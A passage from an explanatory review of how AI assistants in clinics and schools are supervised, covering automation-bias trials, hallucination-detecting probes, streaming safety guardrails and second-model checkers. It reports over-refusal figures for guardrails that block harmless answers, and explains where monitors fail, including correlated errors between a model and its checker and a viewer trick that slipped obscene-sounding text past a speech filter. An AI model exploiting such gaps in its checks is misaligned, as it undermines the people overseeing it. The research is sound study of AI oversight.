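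Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed set contained no planted error. If physicians did as well on those as the other group did overall, their average on the three flawed cases was

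2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7%,

which is 23 points lower. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70% of the physicians did so, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who read the wrong advice may therefore have been larger still.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were even easier to mislead. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed an AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

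| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. A clinic that used a good AI system and checked only the radiologists' overall accuracy would not have noticed how much less often the inexperienced ones caught the system's errors.

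A doctor who agrees with an AI system's wrong advice may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses, but in some randomly chosen consultations the doctor could not see its suggestions. The researchers used errors the assistant made by itself on difficult cases rather than planting them.

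When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the harm the suggestion caused than the full 55.8%, although it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors include the correct diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

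This experiment comes closest to live work, because the doctors had to listen, ask questions and judge the suggestions at the same time. But they worked from home in a quiet room with a headset, so the results might be worse in a busy clinic.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Researchers studying aviation first described automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A person may follow wrong advice, as the radiologists did, or overlook a problem because the machine has not raised an alarm. For example, a teacher who reads only the conversations that a dashboard flags may miss problems in the others.

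People cannot easily tell when an AI is making their answers worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) asked 185 medical students to rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They knew the AI had changed their minds but apparently could not tell whether it had improved their rankings.

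Mental load makes the bias worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research in which people were especially likely to skip checking automated advice when they had a lot to think about at once. A tutor with three or four open chats is in this position. The registry entry for the Pakistani trial on MedPath also lists time pressure, tiredness during long shifts and financial incentives for speed as likely causes of the bias.

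Monitoring is tiring even when it looks easy. In an experiment published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed clearly more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Watching a mostly accurate chatbot is more interesting, but it also involves long stretches in which nothing requires action.

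Rarity can also make people miss more of what they are looking for, even in a short session. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up the search sooner and need stronger evidence before they say something is there.

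A supervisor has a further reason to let a doubtful draft pass. If nearly all drafts are correct, most of the supervisor's suspicions will be mistaken, just as most of a guardrail's flags are false alarms when errors are rare. Investigating each suspicion delays the user and usually finds no error.

The experiments with doctors are not a good test of whether people notice rare errors. Errors affected three of the six cases in Pakistan and 12 of the last 40 mammograms, whereas the LearnLM reviewers counted about one in 720 drafts. Participants who meet an obvious error early may also become suspicious of everything that follows, which would make detection look better than it is in ordinary work. An approval rate such as Eedi's 76.4% does not show whether supervisors notice errors, because careful and careless supervisors would both approve most drafts from a good model.

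### When experts do catch errors

Doctors who correct computer-written notes of their own consultations are much better at catching errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a reduction of almost nine-tenths, close to the 90% detection rate assumed in the first section. The doctor was in the room and remembers what the patient said, so many errors contradict something the doctor knows. Errors were also common enough for doctors to expect them. Missing information was still hard to spot, as it was for the physicians who watched AMIE.

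Experts also do well when finding errors is their only task. To get the 7% error rate in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, one researcher, who also grades the real exam, read each feedback text with the correct solutions available and no student waiting for a reply. A second researcher then checked the texts marked as wrong. They disagreed about eight and changed five of the labels. Because the second researcher checked only the marked texts, this procedure can't show how many errors the first one missed.

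Experts' checks depend on what the answer looks like. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers tested a system that answers questions about scientific literature. One noticed that an answer treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible, an error that takes knowledge of the field to recognise. But only one of the ten checked the system's citations without a specific reason. Others found wrong citations by chance.

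People catch errors most easily when they already have what they need to check the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes, citing earlier research, that people defer to the machine more when its answer is harder to verify. A mathematics tutor can redo a short calculation in a few seconds. A doctor reading a recommendation about an unfamiliar drug may have to look up the dose, the patient's other medicines and the current guideline, which takes longer than accepting the recommendation.

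### Training and more time

The Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of training in AI literacy do not make doctors safe from wrong advice. The training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Training in the subject itself has better support. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast imaging decisions with about 20 resident doctors. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high at the higher of two training levels (odds ratio 0.09), though the exact figure is very uncertain because the sample was so small.

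Telling people where a system tends to fail seems more useful than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest and most mixed effects for warnings that an AI can make mistakes. In one study they reviewed, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of a system's typical errors helped people verify its answers in three kinds of task. This approach takes no extra time during a conversation. Eedi, for example, could show new tutors the five known LearnLM errors and tell them to compare each draft with what the pupil has just written.

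More time helps only if people use it to check. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than a supervisor of a live chat could take, and many still accepted wrong recommendations. *For the record* describes a simulation in which doctors took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which is probably longer than a pupil or patient in a text chat would wait.

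Smaller increases in review time are feasible, but they reduce the number of users one person can supervise. If each user sends a message every 60 seconds, increasing the review from 15 to 30 seconds cuts the maximum from four chats to two. Reviewers may do better to approve greetings and encouragement quickly and spend longer on drafts that contain a calculation, a diagnosis or an instruction.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

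Someone who has already written down an answer is more likely to notice when the AI disagrees. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving a diagnosis, while others gave their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's. Both groups then received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

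Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians with ordinary resources and no AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI first was significantly better, by 8.9 points. This is a poor result for answering first, but the researchers had not planted errors, and the AI alone did at least as well as the physicians who used it. Doctors lose little by following an AI that is usually right. Answering first should help when the AI is wrong, but this trial was not designed to measure that.

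That independence can be lost if the AI sees the physician's answer before giving its own. In a sample of the trial's cases where this happened, 48% of the AI's answers included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses, compared with only 3% when the AI went first. If a supervisor's answer is supposed to be a separate check, the software must keep it from the model until the model has finished.

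Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers left out physicians who had not followed the instructions. A minute's delay on every message is too long for a live chat, and a tutor who writes a full reply before seeing the AI's draft gains almost nothing from it. A tutor or clinician could instead record only one important point first, such as the answer to the sum or whether the patient needs urgent care. The draft would appear a few seconds later, and any disagreement on that point would be obvious.

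### Showing sources, explanations or a rating

Sources make an answer easier to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians working in dermatology a tool called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw the answer from CORA, running on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own.

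The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The sources helped them recognise good advice. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 76.9% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34.0% if none did.

Physicians who were right when CORA was wrong kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases. They did so in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) when they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought one did.

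These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting sources at random. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because CORA's answer had already convinced them. The risk is still plausible, because a source can be genuine and relevant without answering the question about this patient, and a reader who finds a familiar phrase in it may stop reading. Reading it properly would also take much longer than the 11 seconds per draft available to a busy Eedi tutor.

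Explanations have had mixed results too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. They corrected only 47.5% of its errors when they saw its explanations, though this was more than with any other form of support. Explanations may have worked relatively well here because an LSAT question contains everything needed to test the argument. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. The AI's explanations did not significantly protect them. These were highlighted images, which show which parts of an image the AI relied on but not whether it was right.

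Rating each answer can direct attention to the doubtful ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the 2025 trial, the physicians diagnosed six cases, and the recommendations for three contained planted errors. The recommendations came from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for every case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

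The physicians with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This gain is roughly half the loss in the 2025 trial, but the trials used different models and physicians, so the comparison does not show that ratings undo half the harm. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the lights rather than the benchmark figure. In a live chat, running the three models would delay either the answer or its light, and a supervisor might trust a green light too much. Whether people heed such automatic warnings is a separate question from how well the warnings identify errors.

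### Planting errors to keep supervisors alert

Planted errors can also be part of the work itself. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This makes targets less rare and measures each screener's detection rate.

For an AI tutor, the software could show the supervisor a false draft about once in every 50 drafts. If the supervisor approves it, the software blocks the message and explains the error. In either case, the software then reveals that it was a test and shows the real draft. The pupil never sees the false draft and waits only for one additional review.

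At Eedi's estimated maximum of 330 drafts an hour, this would add between six and seven planted errors an hour and about 2% more reviewing. A hundred planted errors would take about 15 hours of supervision. If the tutors caught 90 of them, their true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 83% and 94%. At LearnLM's natural error rate, tutors would need about 218 hours to see a hundred errors.

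The experiments by Jones and colleagues support the feedback part of this idea, since participants learned to distrust a bad assistant only when they found out it had been wrong. But those participants judged an assistant that was wrong half the time or always. No trial described here tests whether planted errors keep supervisors of a mostly accurate chatbot alert over months of work. One in 50 is still rare, so the gain in attention could be small.

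The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If they are all arithmetic mistakes, supervisors will learn to check arithmetic and may overlook a misleading explanation or a missing warning. The clinic or school should therefore take its examples from errors in past conversations. It should also count how often supervisors reject good drafts or make them worse, because a supervisor who expects planted errors may start changing messages that were fine.

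Tests with planted errors need a different design when the supervisor watches live, because the user would see the error at the same moment as the supervisor. The software could add a recorded or simulated conversation to the real ones on the supervisor's screen. This takes attention away from real users, so it suits a supervisor who follows several quiet chats better than a physician who watches a single patient.

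## Software that checks an answer as it is being written

A busy Eedi tutor has only seconds for each draft, and one teacher can't read all the AI messages a large class receives. Software can check a sentence in a few hundredths of a second, and it can follow as many conversations as the available computers can handle.

False statements are harder to detect than harmful content because they can look almost identical to true ones. "Adults can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day" is standard advice, but changing the 4 to 40 could kill someone who followed it. A filter that looks only for harmful language would probably let both versions through.

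### Training a classifier on invented names and dates

Earlier software for checking long answers split the text into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each and then judged them. One sentence can contain dozens of claims, and each may need several searches, so the result comes far too late for a live conversation. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did the searching in advance and used the results to train a small classifier that can work without any searches.

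The researchers first needed text containing many hallucinations. They wrote thousands of questions about specialist topics, famous people, scholarly references and court cases, and asked models such as Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to answer with as many specific details as possible, because models tend to invent some details when they have to supply many.

Next, the researchers had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, find the names, dates, citations and similar details in each answer and look them up on the web. It labelled each detail as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. They chose such details because each has a clear beginning and end in the text, so the label applies to exact words.

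The labels were imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling model found 729 (80.6%) but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The researchers trained the classifier on labels like these and also used them to measure its accuracy on long answers.

The classifier reads the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every piece of text. The classifier takes the list from a layer near the end and calculates

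score = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*).

Here **h** is the list of numbers for the current piece of text, **w** is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers adjusted the weights so that hallucinated details scored high and supported ones scored low. Researchers call this kind of classifier a probe. A more accurate version also adds small trainable parts to the language model, which can slightly change what the model writes.

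The software scores each piece of text as the model produces it. It treats a name or date as suspicious if any of its pieces scores high, since the error may be in just one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" might be wrong.

Probes add very little work because they use internal numbers that the model has to compute anyway. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed several probes on an older model, Llama-2-7B, in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. The probes took between 0.15 and 6.66 milliseconds per answer, while writing the answer took about 4.3 seconds.

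### How many hallucinations the classifier catches

Obeso and colleagues compared their classifier with methods that measure the model's uncertainty. One of these, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. It is slow and misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false item a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B with the more accurate version of the classifier. The last two columns give the share of false items caught when the detector also flags 10% of the true ones.

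| Test | AUC, best earlier method | AUC, classifier | Caught, best earlier method | Caught, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.90 | 39% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.91 | 26% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.98 | 55% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.88 | 43% | 65% |

The results for medicine and mathematics are encouraging because the classifier had not been trained on either test. But patients and pupils usually get long answers, and in those the classifier still misses more than a quarter of the hallucinated details.

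It can also miss false statements that contain only real names. "Alexander Fleming discovered insulin" combines a real scientist with a real hormone, and only the connection between them is wrong. The Scratch tutor's claim that a child's blocks were nested correctly contained no name or date. Obeso and colleagues did not design their classifier to catch such errors, or answers that contradict a document the user supplied.

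### Declining to answer when the risk is high

A live score lets software act before the answer is finished. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. If any piece of an answer scored above a chosen threshold, the software stopped the model and replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know".

Without the software, Llama-3.3-70B tried to answer about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more reliable, but the software also stopped many correct ones. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, it had to stop about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical for ordinary use.

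Stopping at the first suspicious word would do even more harm in long answers. If an answer contains ten correct details and each has a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, assuming the alarms are independent. Marking the doubtful phrase would be less disruptive than withholding the whole answer.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) also uses the score, but to correct an answer while the model is still writing it. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and they built on the question set from the 2025 study. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the software asks the model to keep, retract or correct it. The software then inserts any retraction or correction into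 the answer and lets the model continue.

With this system and additional training, Google's Gemma-3-12B produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Repairing false claims directly accounted for 13 of these percentage points. Another 35 came from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of its answer after a correction. The training contributed the other 10.

Good laboratory results do not guarantee good results in live use. The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 when the researchers gave it claims that another model had already marked out. In live use, it had to rely on the first probe to find the claims, and the system caught 56% of the false ones. About 85% of its flags were right. It corrected 22% of the hallucinations it caught, properly retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. The best results also required the model to write 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim, which takes computing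 power and perhaps time that a live service can't spare.

### Whether these detectors really recognise falsehood

Some published results are too good to take at face value. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUC of at least 0.997 on part of HaluEval, a popular test. A month earlier, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) had shown in *PARALLAX* how such a score can arise. In four of the six tests they examined, including HaluEval, the model's input contains both the correct and the false answer. A crude comparison of the two answers' wording, with no access to the model, scored 0.98 on HaluEval.

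Hussain and Kantarcioglu then used two tests in which models had written their answers freely. On HaluBench, the best probes still reached about 0.91, while methods not trained on labelled examples did little better than guessing. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Obeso and colleagues also used freely written answers, so their results do not have the flaw found in HaluEval. Their classifier was never meant to check whether an answer agrees with a supplied document, which is what RAGTruth tests.

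That matters for schools and clinics, where many assistants answer from approved documents. For these assistants, comparing the answer with the document seems more promising than reading the model's internal activity. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reached an AUC of 0.84 on RAGTruth this way. Its detector scores single words, while the *PARALLAX* methods score whole answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The detector also reads the text in both directions, so it would need to wait for at least part of the answer before judging it.

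Probes can also learn clues that work only on a particular test. Wrong answers in one test may be longer than right ones, for instance, and a probe that relies on length will fail elsewhere. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) designed their training labels to remove such clues. This improved results on unfamiliar tests in five of six comparisons, but the AUC on those tests was still only 0.57 to 0.74. They used small models with two or three billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

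For short answers, a probe may not be necessary. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the confidence a model assigns to its own words detected errors in trivia answers better than simple probes did, by up to 0.157 in AUC. In the 2025 study, one such measure also narrowly beat the simpler probe on trivia for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B (0.94 against 0.92), but the probe was clearly better on long answers.

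Attaching a probe to a model requires access to its internal activity. A school that rents an assistant running on GPT or Gemini doesn't have that access, so it would depend on the developer. The school could also run a second, open model over the finished text and probe that model instead. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually lowered the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

### Checking mathematics while the model writes

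Software can catch some of a mathematics tutor's errors more simply. The software in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) picks out each equation as soon as the language model completes it and passes it to a computer algebra program while the model continues writing. This kind of check would catch a tutor telling a child that seven times eight is 54, an error that OpenAI's moderation model would miss. The check would not catch a correct equation that was wrong for the problem.

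Catching faulty reasoning requires a more flexible detector. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small separate models to mark the wrong parts of a mathematical solution. On one test, their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 63.6 out of 100 for locating errors, compared with 55.1 for a reasoning model about fifty times its size. But it flagged about 5% of the text in flawless solutions, and about 10% on competition problems, while the reasoning model flagged less than 1%. A detector with 8 billion parameters had far fewer false alarms than the smallest one. A tutoring company should look at both the error-location score and the false-alarm rate before choosing a detector.

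An early mistake can also spoil every later step of a solution. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore track the reliability of both the latest step and the whole argument so far.

### Harmful content: the whole answer, each word or each sentence

Software that checks every word as it is written can react almost immediately, but it may misunderstand an unfinished sentence. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guardrail that blocks an answer at the word "overdose" when the answer is about preventing one. Software that waits for the whole answer has the most context, but by then the user has either read the answer or waited for it.

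Their solution is a second, slower check that starts when the fast one flags the text. It predicts how the text will continue and reasons about the context, then classifies the answer as safe or unsafe. The software blocks the answer only if both checks classify it as unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless questions, this reduced the average rate of wrongful refusals from 28.4% to 7.2%. The model continues writing while the second check runs, so the service must either hold the text back or accept that the user may see some of it before the check finishes.

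*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks an answer one sentence at a time. It holds each new sentence in a hidden buffer until it has judged the answer up to that point, then shows the sentence to the user if the text is safe. The check mostly runs while the language model writes the next sentence.

A typical answer in their test had 16 short chunks of about ten word pieces each, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model had to pause for every check, the total delay would be

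16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds.

A model that writes 160 word pieces a second takes 62.5 milliseconds to write the next chunk, and the check on the previous chunk finishes in that time. Only the last check adds delay, so the total delay falls to 36 milliseconds. This total excludes the wait for the first chunk, which the user would otherwise have seen appear word by word. That wait is half a second for a slow model that writes 20 word pieces a second.

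Across five tests, SentGuard detected an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences. It detected about 80% in the first sentence, so in roughly one harmful answer in ten, the user would see one sentence before the software intervened. That sentence may well be harmless, because in many bad answers the harmful part comes later.

Running an ordinary whole-answer guardrail after every sentence does not work nearly as well. On SentGuard's test set, one such guardrail, LlamaGuard3-8B, wrongly flagged 59% of the harmless answers at some point. SentGuard's training included thousands of unfinished answers, from which it learned to recognize harmless beginnings.

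StreamGuard tries to predict how harmful an answer will be once it is finished. To train it, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, had four language models write four continuations each for every unfinished answer. Another model rated how harmful each of the 16 completed answers was, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average, which served as the risk score. An unfinished answer that has just introduced the first step in building a bomb gets a high score even though it does not yet contain any instructions.

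| | SentGuard | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 90.5% within two sentences | 95.1% overall, 92.6% by the end of the sentence where the harm begins |
| Harmless answers flagged | 7.41% | 4.5% |
| Time per check | 36 milliseconds | 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to tell which system is better. StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the harmful answers and caught another 2.5% late. Even when a harmful answer is caught "on time", the user may already have read most of a harmful sentence if the text appears word by word. A service could reduce this risk by combining the two ideas, predicting the danger early and holding each sentence until it is complete.

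If the false alarm rates in the tests applied to a school's conversations, the software would cut off between 45 and 74 of every 1,000 harmless answers. The tests contain many sensitive questions, so the rate should be much lower in an algebra lesson, but false alarms could be a serious nuisance in lessons about sex, drugs or war.

### Why most warnings are wrong when errors are rare

The first section's imaginary guardrail flagged 5% of correct answers, and only about one of its warnings in four was right. A detector of false statements that flags 10%, the rate in Obeso and colleagues' comparison, does even worse. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 sentences and 20 of them are false. A detector catches 80% of the false sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Then

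correct warnings = 20 × 0.80 = 16,

false alarms = 980 × 0.10 = 98,

share of warnings that are right = 16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%.

This detector is slightly better than the one Obeso and colleagues built for long answers, but six out of seven of its warnings are still wrong. If one sentence in five were false, two thirds of its warnings would be right. The same detector therefore looks much better in a test with many errors than with an assistant that makes few. The questions in the Goodfire test were designed to draw out long, detailed answers, so many of the claims were probably false, which would help explain why 85% of the flags were right.

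Itkin's detector had this problem on real data. In the RAGTruth dataset, 5.6% of the words are hallucinated. The detector had a respectable AUC of 0.84, but its F1 score was only about 0.24. The F1 score combines the share of hallucinated words the detector catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect detector would score 1.

A teacher who spent 15 seconds on each of the 114 warnings would need 28.5 minutes, or nearly two minutes for every real error. A doctor who had to look up a dose or a guideline might need two minutes per warning, or almost four hours in total. Both would soon give the warnings less attention.

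The warnings are still useful for deciding what to read first. A flagged sentence is seven times as likely to be false as an average one, and reading all 1,000 sentences would take the teacher more than four hours. But a teacher should never rely on a warning alone to tell a pupil that an answer was wrong. The lack of a warning doesn't prove that a sentence is right either, because four of the 886 sentences the detector did not flag are false.

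Making the detector stricter would reduce the false alarms, but it would usually miss more errors too. To catch 80% of the errors and have half of its warnings be right, the detector could flag only about 1.6% of the true sentences.

### Checking against sources or with a second model

Software can also check a claim by looking it up. The system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) lets a language model use web search, two academic search tools and a program that runs code. The model can gather evidence on a claim in up to eight rounds. If each round took two seconds, the longest checks would take 16 seconds. That would be too long for every sentence of a chat but acceptable for a claim about a medicine.

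Searching a fixed set of approved documents is quicker, and schools and clinics can prepare the set in advance. However, the software can find the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict. In one experiment in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the software retrieved all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims. Of its 62 errors on these claims, 56 occurred even though it had that evidence. When it searched much larger collections, missing evidence became the main cause of errors. It made 37 errors because the evidence was not in the collection, 28 because the search failed to find it, and 20 when it had all the evidence it needed.

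A second language model often makes the judgement. In *SAFE* (2026), the second model checks each step of an argument against the source passages, and the first model must repair a faulty step before it continues. This stops one mistake from leading to others, but the user has to wait for every check. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) measured this delay for a system that checks claims about a video against its images. On a laptop, checking a claim took about a quarter as long as writing it, so checking would make the user wait about a quarter longer, or less if the two overlap.

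The second model may get the same facts wrong as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models and found that they often make the same mistakes. The overlap was larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so replacing both models with better ones does not remove the problem.

Suppose the first model makes 20 errors and the second would normally miss 20% of them, or four. If ten of the errors come from a misconception that both models share, the second could miss all ten, plus two of the other ten at its usual rate, so 12 errors would get through. For example, if a tutor and its checker both reproduce a common myth about history, the checker could keep approving that error indefinitely.

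Using a different kind of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make judgements. Both kinds tended to be wrong in the same places, and combining them helped only slightly. A checker given a reliable source depends less on what it learned in training, though it can still misread the source. A calculation done by ordinary software avoids the shared misconception.

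### Speech cannot be taken back

Software that checks a voice assistant's answers has to check each sentence before the assistant speaks it. The assistant can correct a spoken sentence only by saying something else, and by then the listener may have acted on it or stopped listening. A chat service can delete a sentence it has already shown or put a correction beside it.

How easily software can check a spoken answer depends on how the assistant works. Some voice assistants write a text answer and then convert it to speech, so software can check the text first. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes others that process and produce speech more directly, including some that can listen and talk at the same time. For these, the checker needs a transcript that keeps up with the voice, or has to judge the sound itself. Yu and colleagues did not test SentGuard on speech. They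 point out that harmful content in sound may unfold continuously, without the sentence boundaries that SentGuard relies on.

The first sentence is the hardest to check without delaying the reply. The GPT-4o voice tutor in the German study replied after about a third of a second. A model that writes 40 word pieces a second takes about that long to write a ten-word sentence, so waiting for the whole sentence would roughly double the delay, even before the check. The software can check later sentences while the assistant is speaking. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, the assistant takes four seconds to say ten words, which is enough time for SentGuard or even a second model to check the next sentence.

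During a longer check, a voice assistant needs to say something to fill the silence. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes one that can report its progress aloud while another program is working. A medical voice assistant could say that it is looking up the dose and give the figure only once the check is done, as a pharmacist might.

*Ottilie* (2026) describes an AI live shopping host of the same name that talked to viewers on the streaming platform Twitch. One filter removed unsafe messages before they reached the model. Another checked everything the host might say aloud, including its own replies, prepared lines, and viewers' comments and names. On the first night, some viewers sent text that looked meaningless but sounded obscene when read out, so a filter for speech must check how words sound as well as how they are spelled.

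Ottilie's voice began speaking each sentence as soon as the model had finished it. The system was still slow, although limiting the length of its replies cut the wait for the first sentence from 15.9 to 8.2 seconds. At one stage, the captions ran more than ten seconds ahead of the voice, and the developers had to hold them back. A supervisor could use such a gap to read the text and stop the voice before it reaches a bad sentence. But eight seconds of silence would be too long for a child asking a tutor for help.

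If a false statement gets through, the assistant should stop and say clearly which part was wrong. A teacher who cannot hear the pupils' headsets, as in the Scratch lessons, would also need a transcript with the doubtful sentence marked.

### How software and a supervisor can divide the work

Software can act alone when its checks are reliable and a mistake would do little harm. For example, it can block an obvious threat or have the model redo a sum that a calculator has shown to be wrong. Other suspected errors should go to a person, who can consider what the particular pupil or patient needs.

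*Epistemic Throughput* (2026) studies this kind of arrangement mathematically, with quick checks on many items and careful checks on a few. It starts from the premise that AI can produce text and find possible evidence with little effort, while the attention needed to verify them remains scarce. If a system sends too many warnings, the supervisor becomes the bottleneck.

In a class of 100, the detector in the worked example would raise warnings faster than a teacher could deal with them. An assistant like ClassAid's would send such a class 41 messages a minute. Even if each message contained only one sentence, the detector would raise nearly five warnings a minute. At 15 seconds each, they would take 70 seconds of the teacher's time every minute. A class of 30 would need about 21 seconds a minute, which is possible during an exercise if the teacher does little else.

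A second automatic check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a slower checker reviews the 114 flagged sentences, confirms 80% of the real errors and wrongly marks 10% of the true sentences as errors. The supervisor then receives about 13 correct warnings and 10 false alarms, so 57% are right. However, about seven of the 20 errors now escape, up from four. These figures assume that the two checkers make independent mistakes, and the work on correlated errors suggests that they often won't. In medicine, it may be better to use the second check to rank the warnings than to remove any.

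Little of the evidence comes from real use. g-AMIE combined a guardrail with a physician's approval, but its patients were actors. ClassAid's alerts were about students' behaviour, not false answers, and the physicians who saw traffic-light ratings were working on written cases. No trial described here measures how many false statements a supervisor using a hallucination detector catches in live conversations.

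A school or clinic that tries a detector should also have someone read a random sample of the answers that raised no warning, because otherwise it cannot know what the detector misses. In the worked example, a sample of 50 unflagged sentences would have only about a one-in-five chance of including an error. Staff would learn very little from one lesson's sample, so they would need to add up the results over many lessons or clinic days.

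## Public chatbots with no one checking before release

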